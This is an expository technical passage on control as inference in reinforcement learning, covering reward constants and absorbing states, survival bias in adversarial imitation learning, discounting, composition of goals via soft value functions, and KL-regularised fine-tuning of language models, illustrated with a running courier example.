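Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer because they are always valid. But when an agent learns its own internal states with neural networks, the designer may not know what those states mean and may find it easier to specify preferred observations. Champion and colleagues also find a published justification for the state-based score, but it accounts for only two of the four formulations. All four can be derived from the observation-based score, which has no such justification.

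They also show what happens if an agent's preferences follow all the same rules as its beliefs. Suppose that the preferred distribution uses the true sensor model and that an observation supports the same conclusions about the state under both distributions. By Bayes' rule, this means

P(o|s) P(s)/P(o) = P(o|s) P̃(s)/P̃(o)

The sensor model P(o|s) cancels, so P̃(s) is proportional to P(s). Since both sum to one, they are equal. A courier who expected half the parcels to be late would then have to prefer that half be late. Champion and colleagues trace the second assumption to a derivation that Parr and Friston published in 2019, and note that more recent presentations of active inference omit it.

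## When does adding a constant to every reward change behaviour?

Adding a constant to every reward changes behaviour if the agent's choices affect how long an episode (one run of the task) lasts. If the length is fixed, the constant adds the same amount to every plan, so behaviour stays the same. If only chance can end the episode, the constant makes no difference in the variational version, but it can reverse the agent's choice under exact conditioning.

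### Episodes of fixed and variable length

If every episode lasts T steps, adding a constant c to each reward adds cT to every plan's total, with or without an entropy bonus. Under exact conditioning, this multiplies every plan's weight by exp(cT/τ), a factor that cancels in Bayes' rule. A designer can therefore subtract the highest reward from every reward, as the optimality likelihood requires, without changing behaviour.

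Now suppose the courier can go home early. The day's three deliveries have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, so making all three earns 6 and stopping after the first earns 3. Subtracting 3 from each reward changes these totals to −3 and 0, and the courier goes home after one delivery.

The ranking changes because the designer subtracted nothing from the rewards after the courier goes home. Reinforcement learning usually represents the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, note that this state can represent a goal when all other rewards are negative and an undesirable ending when they are all positive. If no reward can be above zero, the agent can never do better than to have finished.

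Also subtracting 3 from the absorbing state's reward solves the problem. Going home after one delivery then scores 0 − 3 − 3 = −6, which is again 3 less than making all three deliveries. Each step at home now has an optimality likelihood of exp(−3/τ) instead of 1.

A preferred distribution can cause the same problem. Even a punctual delivery has a log-preference of −0.313, so every further delivery lowers the courier's total if going home scores zero. The constant log Z penalises the longer of two plans, but it cancels when they have the same length, as in the grid world, where every plan had four moves.

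The entropy bonus can have the opposite effect, because each extra step adds another bonus. Suppose the courier can either stop, for a total of 0, or take one more step in which both actions have a reward of −0.5. At τ = 1, that step is worth −0.5 + 0.69 = 0.19 with the entropy bonus and −0.5 with a KL penalty against a uniform policy. The courier therefore favours continuing under the first objective and stopping under the second.

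### Survival and termination bias

Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a given reward function, provided early evidence of how much this constant matters. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier called the discriminator to estimate the probability D that a state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward for each step increases with D.

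Two common choices for this reward are log D, which is never positive, and −log(1 − D), which is never negative. The reward log D has the same form as the reward in control as inference, because its exponential is a probability. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the reward's sign can matter more to the agent's behaviour than what the discriminator has learned.

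In their example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. Another policy returns once from the second state to the first before finishing. The best discriminator for this policy outputs D = 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − D) and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the route with the detour earns 2.44. The agent therefore earns more by looping between the two states, even though the step back correctly earns no reward.

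Kostrikov and colleagues also ran a test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls into a bad pose. They used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step and learned nothing about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A reward of zero at every step would have given it no reason to stay upright.

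The same positive reward failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, or push one block next to another. Without special treatment of the absorbing state, the agent failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) use "survival bias" for the tendency to prolong an episode and "termination bias" for the tendency to end it early. They consider an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. An agent can follow the expert until the last step and then alternate between expert and non-expert actions forever. This earns more than finishing if the discount factor is above 0.618. At 0.99, the loop's return is about 50 times the reward for the final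 step it replaces.

### What researchers have done about the bias

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds the absorbing state to both the expert's demonstrations and the agent's episodes. The discriminator then learns a reward for that state, so finishing can be better or worse than continuing, depending on what the expert did. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks.

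Jena and colleagues found that DAC could still fail when an episode had several possible endings. In one of their grid worlds, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door completed the task. DAC uses the same absorbing state for every ending, so a large reward for reaching it can outweigh the difference between the red door and the others. The always-negative reward also led to poor policies in such environments, because the agent could escape further penalties by ending the episode in any way.

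They proposed the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when a step looks more like the expert's than the agent's and negative otherwise. It outperformed the other methods in their grid worlds with several endings, although they averaged only three runs and used their own version of DAC. Their proof that it avoids both biases assumes an ideal discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that this reward tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, and that agents then often end episodes early. The reward therefore sets zero at a different point, which works well only if the discriminator gives useful values both above and below it.

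Later work encountered the same problem in other methods. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) also studies tasks with several endings, and warns that heavy penalties can push an agent towards the shortest way to end an episode without completing the task. *LS-IQ* (2023) criticises an earlier algorithm for assuming that the absorbing state has a value of zero, and instead calculates this value as r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is the reward for each step there and γ is the discount factor. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar formula in DAC but found it much less stable than learning the value step by step.

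The constant is also a problem when a reward function is learned from human preferences. If people compare video clips of equal length, the constant adds the same amount to both clips, so it can't be inferred from their answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the choice of constant can then determine whether ending an episode is desirable. It proposes including steps in the absorbing state during training, with their reward set to zero. In tests on 30 problems, this brought the learned score of the best action in each state closer to zero, its correct value in that setting, but not all the way.

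Another option is to keep episode lengths fixed. *imitation* (2022), which presents a software library for imitation learning, advises against variable-length environments because they have confounded earlier evaluations. According to the library's documentation, the end of an episode usually signals success, such as reaching a mountain top, or failure, such as dropping a pole. An agent can therefore appear to have learned a task when it has only learned to make episodes longer or shorter.

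### Discounting as a chance of ending

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps in the future a weight of γ^t. Levine suggests including discounting in control as inference by changing the transition probabilities. After every action, the agent moves to an absorbing state with probability 1 − γ, which multiplies the probability of every ordinary transition by γ.

The agent is then still active after t steps with probability γ^t, so its expected undiscounted total equals the expected discounted total in the original problem. Adding c to every reward before the ending raises this total by c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. The variational version keeps the true probability of ending, so its policy does not change either.

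This argument requires the chance of ending to be the same everywhere. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on the agent's state or action. If a dangerous road halves the courier's chance of continuing, adding a positive constant to every reward makes the safe road more attractive.

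Gymnasium is a library of reinforcement learning environments. Its documentation page *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes termination, when the task itself ends the episode, from truncation, when an external condition cuts it short. Earlier versions used one "done" signal for both. A program that assigns zero value to everything after this signal treats an interrupted episode as if the agent had entered the absorbing state.

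### Two plans and one shift

Under exact conditioning, adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's choice even if the agent has no influence over when the process ends. Let γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, and suppose there are at most two steps. Plan A gives rewards of 2 and then 3, while plan B gives 3 and then 0.5. The process ends after the first step with probability 0.5, in which case the agent doesn't receive the second reward.

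The discounted expected rewards are 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 for plan A and 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 for plan B. Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers these totals to −1 and −1.25, so plan A is still better by 0.25.

Exact conditioning gives a plan with rewards r₁ and r₂ the weight

exp(r₁) × [γ exp(r₂) + (1 − γ)]

The last term represents the process ending early. It is multiplied by exp(0) = 1 because the absorbing state has zero reward. If the agent initially considers the plans equally likely, the results are:

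| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational version, original rewards | 3.5 | 3.25 | 56.2% |
| Variational version, after subtracting 3 | −1 | −1.25 | 56.2% |
| Exact conditioning, original rewards | 77.9 | 26.6 | 74.5% |
| Exact conditioning, after subtracting 3 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 40.5% |
| Exact conditioning, after also subtracting 3 from the absorbing state | 0.193 | 0.066 | 74.5% |

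Subtracting 3 turns the weights into valid probabilities but reverses their order. After the shift, plan B's first reward is 0, so the plan counts as a perfect success if the process ends there. Given plan B and success, the probability that the process ended early is 92 per cent, although the true probability is 50 per cent.

The order changes after subtracting about 2.2, but a valid likelihood requires subtracting 3. The original choice returns in the last row because every possible history's total now shifts by the same constant.

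Under exact conditioning, adding a constant to every reward changes behaviour whenever episode length can vary, even by chance, unless the constant is also added in the absorbing state. In the variational version, it does not change behaviour as long as the agent cannot influence when the episode ends.

A designer can also avoid the problem by leaving the process running and multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t before taking the exponential. The plans' weights are then exp(3.5) and exp(3.25), and plan A has a probability of 56.2 per cent both before and after the shift. Rosas and colleagues discount the return this way, which requires the agent to keep track of the current discount.

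These two forms of discounting differ because a random ending adds risk. Su and colleagues give the example of a state with a reward of −0.2 at each step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is always −2. If the process instead continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the total is −2 on average but varies with the number of steps. A risk-averse agent with θ = −0.5 scores this uncertain total at about −6.1, and below θ = −0.53 the score is minus infinity. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor does not appropriately model random termination for risk-averse agents.

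Exact conditioning has the corresponding problem with positive rewards. A constant reward c at every step gives an infinite weight if γ exp(c/τ) is at least 1. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, raising every reward from 0 to 0.011 makes the weight infinite, even though the discounted total reward is only 1.1.

### A prior over the horizon

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to discount that keeps inference equivalent to maximising expected reward. They treat the horizon T, the number of the last step, as unknown and give it the prior

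P(T) = (1 − γ)γ^T, for T = 0, 1, 2, …

For each possible horizon, the agent receives a yes/no reward only at the last step. The probability of "yes" is linear in the ordinary reward, as in Cooper's encoding. Averaging over all horizons gives

P(success) = Σ P(T) E[r_T] = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t r_t]

where r_t is the rescaled reward at step t. The policy most likely to succeed is therefore the one with the highest expected discounted reward. This resembles scoring one randomly chosen day of deliveries, except that earlier days are more likely to be chosen.

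In the example, dividing the rewards by 3 gives success probabilities of 0.67 and 1 for plan A's two steps, and 1 and 0.17 for plan B's. The prior weights the first step by 0.5 and the second by 0.25. If all later steps have zero reward, plan A succeeds with probability 0.583 and plan B with probability 0.542, so plan A is still better.

With an absorbing state, every step before the run ends must be optimal, so a shorter run has fewer chances to fail. Toussaint and Storkey's model removes this advantage because only one step counts in any run. A designer shifting the rewards must still add the constant to the steps after a plan has finished, since one of them may be the step that counts.

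One round of inference from equal odds gives plan A a probability of only 51.9 per cent. Toussaint and Storkey use expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that can repeat the inference, starting each round from the policy produced by the last. Plan A's probability would rise to 67.7 per cent after ten rounds and 97.6 per cent after fifty. Their experiments used a faster update that immediately selects the best action in each state. In a noisy maze with 100 by 100 cells, the resulting policies matched those of two standard planning methods in the states the agent was likely to visit.

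Other priors over T weight future rewards differently. The one above is special because the distribution of the remaining time stays the same however long the agent has been running, so the best action does not depend on the time already spent, as it can when the deadline is known.

### Discounting from axioms

Both of these constructions start with a fixed discount factor. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what kind of discounting follows from axioms about rational choice. He considers preferences over prospects, each of which combines a starting state with a policy for the future. Four of his seven axioms are those of expected utility theory. The others require that the agent:

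- ignores parts of a policy that can never affect what happens;
- ranks future policies the same way before and after taking an action, but before seeing its result;
- gives less and less importance to changes in its policy that begin further in the future.

The second of these requirements produces the discount. Before and after an action, the agent has two utility functions that represent the same preferences over future policies. Such functions can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier, so

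U(s,a,Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′,Π)]

where Π is the policy after action a. The constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount factor, and both can depend on the state and action.

Adding k to every utility leaves all preferences unchanged and, by this equation, adds k(1 − Γ(s,a)) to each reward. If Γ is the same everywhere, this shift is a constant. If Γ varies, adding the same constant to every reward can change the agent's preferences. For example, an undiscounted episode has Γ = 1 until the action that ends it, where Γ = 0. If every policy eventually ends the episode, the designer can add k to the last reward without changing any preference, but adding k to every reward can change preferences.

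Γ can even exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the agent discounts the distant future overall. Treating discounting as a chance that the process ends cannot account for this, because the probability of continuing cannot exceed 1. Earlier work by Meyer and by Epstein ruled out such values by requiring finite utilities for arbitrary sequences, including endless repetitions of one action. Pitis objects that some sequences are impossible, such as repeating the same opening move throughout a chess game, so a rational agent does not need preferences about them.

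Pitis illustrates the limits of a fixed discount with three parallel paths along a cliff. Walking forever on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down but cannot climb up. When he fits a model with γ = 0.9 to the best behaviour and some of the alternatives, the high path gets a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. He proves that every fixed γ below 1 causes this reversal if each path is a single state.

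A fixed discount can still reproduce the best behaviour. For any γ in [0, 1), Pitis constructs a unique reward function that gives each action the correct value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. However, this reward function may rank suboptimal policies incorrectly. This matters for control as inference at a positive temperature, because the soft value of a state also depends on suboptimal later actions.

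## How do goals combine when they are written as probabilities?

Multiplying two optimality likelihoods adds their rewards, so the agent looks for an option that serves both goals. Averaging the likelihoods takes a soft maximum of the rewards, which favours an option that serves either goal well. An agent that has already solved two tasks can sometimes add its solutions to get the exact solution for achieving either goal. Averaging its soft value functions usually gives only an approximate solution for achieving both goals, and the error is larger the more the goals conflict.

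### Both or either

Suppose the courier has one parcel for two neighbours, Ada and Ben, and can leave it at Ada's house, at a shop halfway between them or at Ben's house. The rewards for these options are 0, −1 and −4 for Ada's goal and −4, −1 and 0 for Ben's. Each goal has its own optimality variable, and τ = 1. If the two variables are independent given the option, the probability that both equal 1 is

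exp(r_A) × exp(r_B) = exp(r_A + r_B)

If a fair coin decides whose goal counts, the probability of success is instead ½ exp(r_A) + ½ exp(r_B). The logarithm of this mixture is a soft maximum of the two rewards, never above the larger one and at most log 2 below it. The table shows both scores and how often the courier takes each option if all three are equally likely beforehand.

| Option | Ada | Ben | Product: score | Share | Mixture: score | Share |
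|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's house | 0 | −4 | −4 | 10.7% | −0.675 | 36.7% |
| Shop | −1 | −1 | −2 | 78.7% | −1 | 26.5% |
| Ben's house | −4 | 0 | −4 | 10.7% | −0.675 | 36.7% |

The shop ranks above either house under the product, but below both under the mixture. The mixture gives the chance of passing one test picked at random, so it differs slightly from a logical "or", which gives the chance of passing at least one of the two. That chance is 1 for either house and 0.60 for the shop, so the order here is the same as under the mixture.

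Raising the temperature can make the mixture ("either") favor a compromise, because a soft maximum approaches a plain average as the temperature rises. Above a temperature of about 1.64, the mixture ranks the shop above both houses. At τ = 5, for example, each house scores −1.61 and the shop still scores −1. The product ranks the shop first at every temperature.

### Units and zero points

A single utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit, but combining two requires comparing them. For the product, only the units matter. If we multiply all of Ada's rewards by four, the totals become −4, −5 and −16, and Ada's house has the highest total. Ada's preferences between gambles haven't changed, so they can't determine the right multiplier.

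The mixture also requires the rewards to have a common zero. Subtracting 2 from all of Ada's rewards doesn't change the product's ranking, but in the mixture it raises the share of Ben's house from 36.7 to 63.7 per cent and lowers the share of Ada's to 9.8 per cent. Mixing two preferred distributions sets the zero in one particular way, by requiring each distribution to sum to one. A goal with many acceptable outcomes then has a large Z, so each of those outcomes gets less weight in the mixture.

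The linear encoding, in which the probability of success rises in proportion to utility, swaps the roles of averaging and multiplying. The success probabilities for the three options are 1, 0.75 and 0 for Ada and 0, 0.75 and 1 for Ben. Averaging them gives a weighted sum of utilities, and multiplying them gives the kind of product that John Nash proposed in 1950 for solving bargaining problems. Both methods select the shop here, but they can lead to different choices. An option with utilities of 1 and 0.3 has a higher sum than one with 0.6 and 0.6 (1.3 against 1.2) but a lower product (0.30 against 0.36), because the product gives more weight to equal treatment. Rescaling one person's utilities multiplies every product by the same number, so the choice stays the same, but moving the zero point of their scale can change it.

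Conditioning on both successes also differs from Nash's rule when the outcome is random. If a coin toss decides between the two houses, one neighbour always gets a utility of zero, so the probability of satisfying both is zero. Nash's rule multiplies the expected utilities, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### Adding solved problems together

Planning over many steps takes a lot of computation, so it would help if a courier could combine separate solutions to Ada's and Ben's problems instead of planning again. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) identifies a class of problems where the combined solution is exact for "either".

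In these problems, a default distribution p(x′|x) describes how the state changes if the controller does nothing. The controller can choose other probabilities but pays the KL divergence from the default, as well as a cost q(x) in each state and a final cost f(x) when the task ends. Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from state x onwards, and define the desirability z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Then

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

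The equation is linear in z, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. If two problems differ only in their final costs, adding their desirabilities with weights w₁ and w₂ solves the problem with the final cost

f(x) = −log(w₁ exp(−f₁(x)) + w₂ exp(−f₂(x)))

This is the soft maximum again, written for costs. The best controller for the combined problem is a mixture of the original controllers, each weighted in proportion to w_k z_k(x).

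For example, suppose Ada and Ben live at opposite ends of a street with three stops between them. By default the courier steps left or right at random, and each stop adds a cost of 0.22. The final cost is 0 at the intended house and 4 at the other. With equal w's, Ada's controller has a weight of 83 per cent when the courier is one stop from her house and 50 per cent at the middle stop.

Todorov applied the method to a simulated two-joint arm with about 20 million discrete states. Mixing the controllers for two targets that were far apart produced a controller that went to one or the other, depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand on the way. Todorov notes that targets closer together, or less steep final costs, would produce a controller that interpolates between them. Less steep costs act like the higher temperature that made the courier's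 mixture favour the shop.

The same paper approximates a family of 200 final costs using 40 or 70 components. Some components take negative values, so their sum can be negative near the boundary. The cost is undefined wherever this happens, because it depends on the logarithm of the sum. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) builds a hierarchical planner on the addition rule.

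The backward messages in exact conditioning follow the same recursion, so they also add. But a courier who cannot change the odds becomes risk-seeking under exact conditioning.

### Why "both" is only approximate

Desirabilities add, but multiplying two desirabilities does not generally solve the combined problem. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) identifies a special case in which adding the final costs of two problems exactly adds their value functions. In that case, the recursion averages costs under fixed default dynamics, so the agent does not choose between goals along the way.

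Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tried averaging the soft Q-functions of separately trained policies to get the best policy for the average of their rewards. Soft Q-functions use a log-sum-exp over actions in place of the maximum. For a single decision, the Q-functions are just the rewards, so the average is exact. Over several steps, the average overestimates the soft Q-function for the averaged reward.

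Suppose one road leads to a depot that is worth −0.9 to each neighbour. Another leads to a square, from which the courier can go to Ada's house, the shop or Ben's house. With a KL penalty against a uniform policy and τ = 1, the road to the square is worth log((1 + 0.368 + 0.018)/3) = −0.77 for Ada's goal and the same for Ben's, so the average is also −0.77 and the square looks better than the depot. But the average rewards at the three drop-off points are −2, −1 and −2, so the road's true value for the average reward is −1.55. A policy based on the averaged values takes the road to the square 53.2 per cent of the time, whereas the best policy for the average reward takes it 34.4 per cent of the time.

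The average counts Ada's benefit from going to Ada's house and Ben's from going to Ben's, although the courier has only one parcel. The overestimate of 0.78 equals

−τ log Σ √(π_A(a) π_B(a))

where π_A and π_B are the policies for the two goals at the square. This is τ times half the Rényi divergence of order ½, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. It is zero if the policies agree.

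Haarnoja and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total overestimate, which depends on the divergences the agent may encounter later. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that a weighted average of soft Q-functions is never below the true value for the weighted reward. Two deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical, so Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that deterministic policies are poorly suited to being combined. But lowering the temperature also shrinks the factor τ, and in the example the overestimate rises only to 1 as τ approaches zero.

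In a simulated test, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target point on a tabletop. One policy controlled only the cylinder's left–right position and another only its up–down position. The table compares training on the full task with combining the two policies, for soft Q-learning and two algorithms without an entropy bonus, DDPG and NAF. Each entry is the cylinder's average distance from the target.

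| Target | Soft Q: trained | Combined | DDPG: trained | Combined | NAF: trained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Combining soft Q-functions worked about as well as training on the full task. Combining Q-functions also worked for DDPG, which the bound doesn't cover, so the test gives little evidence that stochastic policies combine better. The two goals were also easy to reconcile, since the left–right goal can be met at any up–down position.

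Haarnoja and colleagues then combined a real robot's policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle, and ran each of the three policies ten times. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in 30 per cent of runs. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in every run.

### Goals that barely overlap

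*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) looks for cases where averaging fails. In an eight-by-eight grid, averaging worked well when one goal was to go left and the other was to go up, because the agent could do both. When the goals were to go left and to go right, the agent following the averaged policy failed to commit to a direction.

In a harder task, each goal had its own reward of 1 in one corner, and the two goals shared a reward of 0.75 in another. The shared reward is best for the average of the two goals, since a reward that serves only one goal is worth 0.5. But each original policy leads to its own goal's reward, so the average of the policies also leads to the separate rewards. Generalised policy improvement, an alternative method, evaluates the existing policies on the combined reward and favours actions after which at least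 one of them would do well. It solved the left–right task but also failed here, because the best behaviour resembles neither original policy.

Hunt and colleagues derive a correction C to subtract from the average. With weights b and 1 − b on the two goals,

C(s,a) = −τγ E[log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp(−C(s′,a′)/τ)]

where γ is the discount factor and the sum is over the next actions a′. For the road to the square, with γ = 1, this gives exactly the missing 0.78. With the exact correction, the agent behaves optimally for any weights.

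They also tested versions of the harder task in continuous spaces, where neural networks had to learn the correction. A point mass and a simulated arm reached the shared reward with the correction, but mostly not with averaging or generalised policy improvement. A simulated four-legged "ant" almost always reached it with either the correction or generalised policy improvement, but not with averaging.

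The correction is a value function that the agent can learn without experience of the combined task, but the agent must learn it for every pair of goals and every weighting. Learning it becomes much harder with more than two goals. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends corrective value functions to other ways of combining rewards.

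Even a perfect planner can have trouble if the preferred distributions barely overlap. Suppose Ada wants the parcel at 10:00 and Ben wants it at 14:00, and a designer models each preference as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The product is a bell curve centred on noon with a standard deviation of 21 minutes. Because it is narrower than either original, it looks like a strong preference for noon, although noon is four of the original standard deviations from both Ada's and Ben's preferred times.

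The tails of the distributions determine this result. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from the preferred time, so two moderate misses lower the score less than one large miss. Relative to a delivery that is perfect for both neighbours, noon scores −16 and 10:00 scores −32. If the designer instead uses much heavier-tailed Cauchy distributions with a half-width of 30 minutes, noon scores −5.67 and 10:00 scores −4.17, so the courier satisfies one neighbour and disappoints the other. The choice therefore depends on how each neighbour feels about a delivery hours from the preferred time, which a designer who chose the bell curve for convenience has probably not considered.

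Hard goals cause a similar problem. If Ada accepts only her own house and Ben only his, the product of their distributions is zero everywhere. Replacing each zero with 0.001 gives each house almost exactly half the probability and the shop 0.05 per cent, so the combined distribution favours places that satisfy either person, although multiplying was meant to require satisfying both.

Normalising the product hides the conflict between the goals. With optimality likelihoods based on the two bell curves, the probability of satisfying both neighbours at noon is exp(−16), or about one in nine million. Conditioning on success discards this number, but a designer could check it first to see whether the goals are compatible.

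### Exact rules for "or", "and" and "not"

van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, prove that an agent can combine soft Q-functions exactly for "either" if actions have certain results and the tasks differ only in their rewards at the final states. The rule is the soft maximum

Q = τ log(w₁ exp(Q₁/τ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/τ))

with weights that sum to one. As the temperature approaches zero, it becomes a plain maximum and the weights stop mattering. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) gives another proof. At a final state the value is the reward, so any rule that combines values correctly everywhere must also be the rule that combines the rewards.

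The rule fails for ordinary actions when their outcomes are random. Suppose a van takes the parcel to Ada's house or Ben's with equal probability. In the variational version at τ = 1, sending the van is worth −2 for each goal, so the rule gives −2. Its true value is −0.675, because each house is worth that much under the equal mixture. One of the goals succeeds wherever the van goes, but neither Q-function alone contains this information. Todorov's controllers avoid the problem because they choose the probabilities of the next state directly.

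Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, extend exact combination to "and" and "not" for agents without an entropy bonus. They use the larger reward for "or" and the smaller for "and". For "not", they subtract a state's reward from the sum of the highest and lowest possible rewards at that state. They reject averaging as a version of "and" because it still gives some reward to a final state that serves only one goal.

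Ordinary value functions don't contain enough information to combine goals with "and". At the square, the best result is 0 for both Ada and Ben, so taking the smaller value gives 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore store a separate value for each final state and heavily penalise the agent for finishing anywhere else. At the square, these extended values are 0, −1 and −4 for Ada and −4, −1 and 0 for Ben. Taking the smaller value for each final state gives −4, −1 and −4. The largest of these is −1, so the square is worth −1, less than the depot.

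The method requires the same conditions as the exact "or", and for all the Boolean laws to hold, every final reward must also take one of two values. In a grid with four rooms, an agent that had learned two tasks, reaching the top two rooms and reaching the left two rooms, could immediately solve all 16 tasks that "and", "or" and "not" can build from them, compared with three using "or" alone. For a grid with 40 goals, the paper reports that 7 base tasks are enough, compared with 40 for the earlier method, although its formula, ⌊log₂ 40⌋ + 1, gives 6. The extended value functions take more experience to learn, so the method is most useful for an agent that will face many tasks.

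*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that under these conditions two base tasks are enough for any number of goals. Every goal is desirable in the first task, and none is desirable in the second. To build a new task, the agent takes the values for desired goals from the first and the values for undesired goals from the second. In the paper's experiments, learning more base tasks did not improve performance.

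They also construct an example with random transitions where this fails. In the worst case, each set of desired goals can need its own optimal policy, and 40 goals have about 1.1 trillion subsets. In the van example, an extended value function for Ada penalises delivery to Ben and vice versa, so the van scores badly on both goals, even though it is perfect for a courier who is happy with either house. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had found that their combined policies stayed optimal or close to it in tests with random transitions. The two results are compatible because the tests covered a particular set of problems, not the worst case.

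### Several criteria for one answer

Developers commonly train a separate reward model for each criterion a language model should satisfy, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, and add the scores. A very high score on one criterion can then compensate for a failure on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms the scores before adding them, so that their sum represents the log-probability that the answer is good on every criterion. The transformation subtracts a reference level from each score and takes the logarithm of the logistic sigmoid of the difference.

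Suppose that, after subtracting the reference levels, one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 for both. The sum favours the first answer, 3 to 2. The sigmoid turns the first answer's scores into probabilities of 0.993 and 0.119, with a product of 0.12. The second answer's probabilities are both 0.731, with a product of 0.53, so the product favours this more balanced answer. The product is the probability of being good on both criteria only if the two judgments are independent given the answer.

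In the paper's experiments, the transformed sum outperformed the plain sum when the model generated many answers and kept the best one, and in reinforcement learning when the model stayed close to its starting point. In both cases the model has little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward, so the paper attributes these gains mainly to the "and" effect.

Developers can also combine models after training. The algorithm in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) takes a reference policy, a tuned policy for each objective and a set of weights. It then builds an answer token by token, tracking several partial answers at once. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) addresses the same problem for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

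If every model starts from the same reference policy and training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, each tuned policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/τ). Multiplying two of them with weights w and 1 − w gives

π₁^w π₂^(1−w) ∝ π_ref exp((w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂)/τ)

The weighted product of the policies is the best policy for the weighted average of the rewards, so no further training is necessary. The weights have to sum to one, because multiplying two policies without weights would count the reference policy twice. The temperatures also have to match, because if one model's temperature is a tenth of the other's, its reward counts ten times as much at equal weights.

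The formula applies to the probabilities of complete answers. Multiplying the models' next-token probabilities and renormalising after each token is equivalent to averaging soft Q-functions, so it has the same optimistic error. A search that compares complete answers by their unnormalised products avoids this error unless it has already discarded the beginning of the best answer.

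## What reward function does a fine-tuned language model imply?

A language model fine-tuned with a KL penalty implies a reward for every answer, equal to the temperature τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before. If training reached its optimum, this implicit reward equals the reward used in training plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. From the two models, we can therefore compare the rewards of answers to the same prompt, but not of answers to different prompts, and we cannot recover τ.

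### From a reward to a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model trained on good examples, which serves as the reference policy π_ref. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give higher rewards to the answers they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy. For a prompt x and an answer y, the objective is

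E_π[r(x,y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

This is the penalised objective from the courier's choice of vehicle, with whole answers in place of vehicles, so the best policy has the same form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) over all possible answers. The proof is the same as for the courier, with τ log Z(x) as the soft value.

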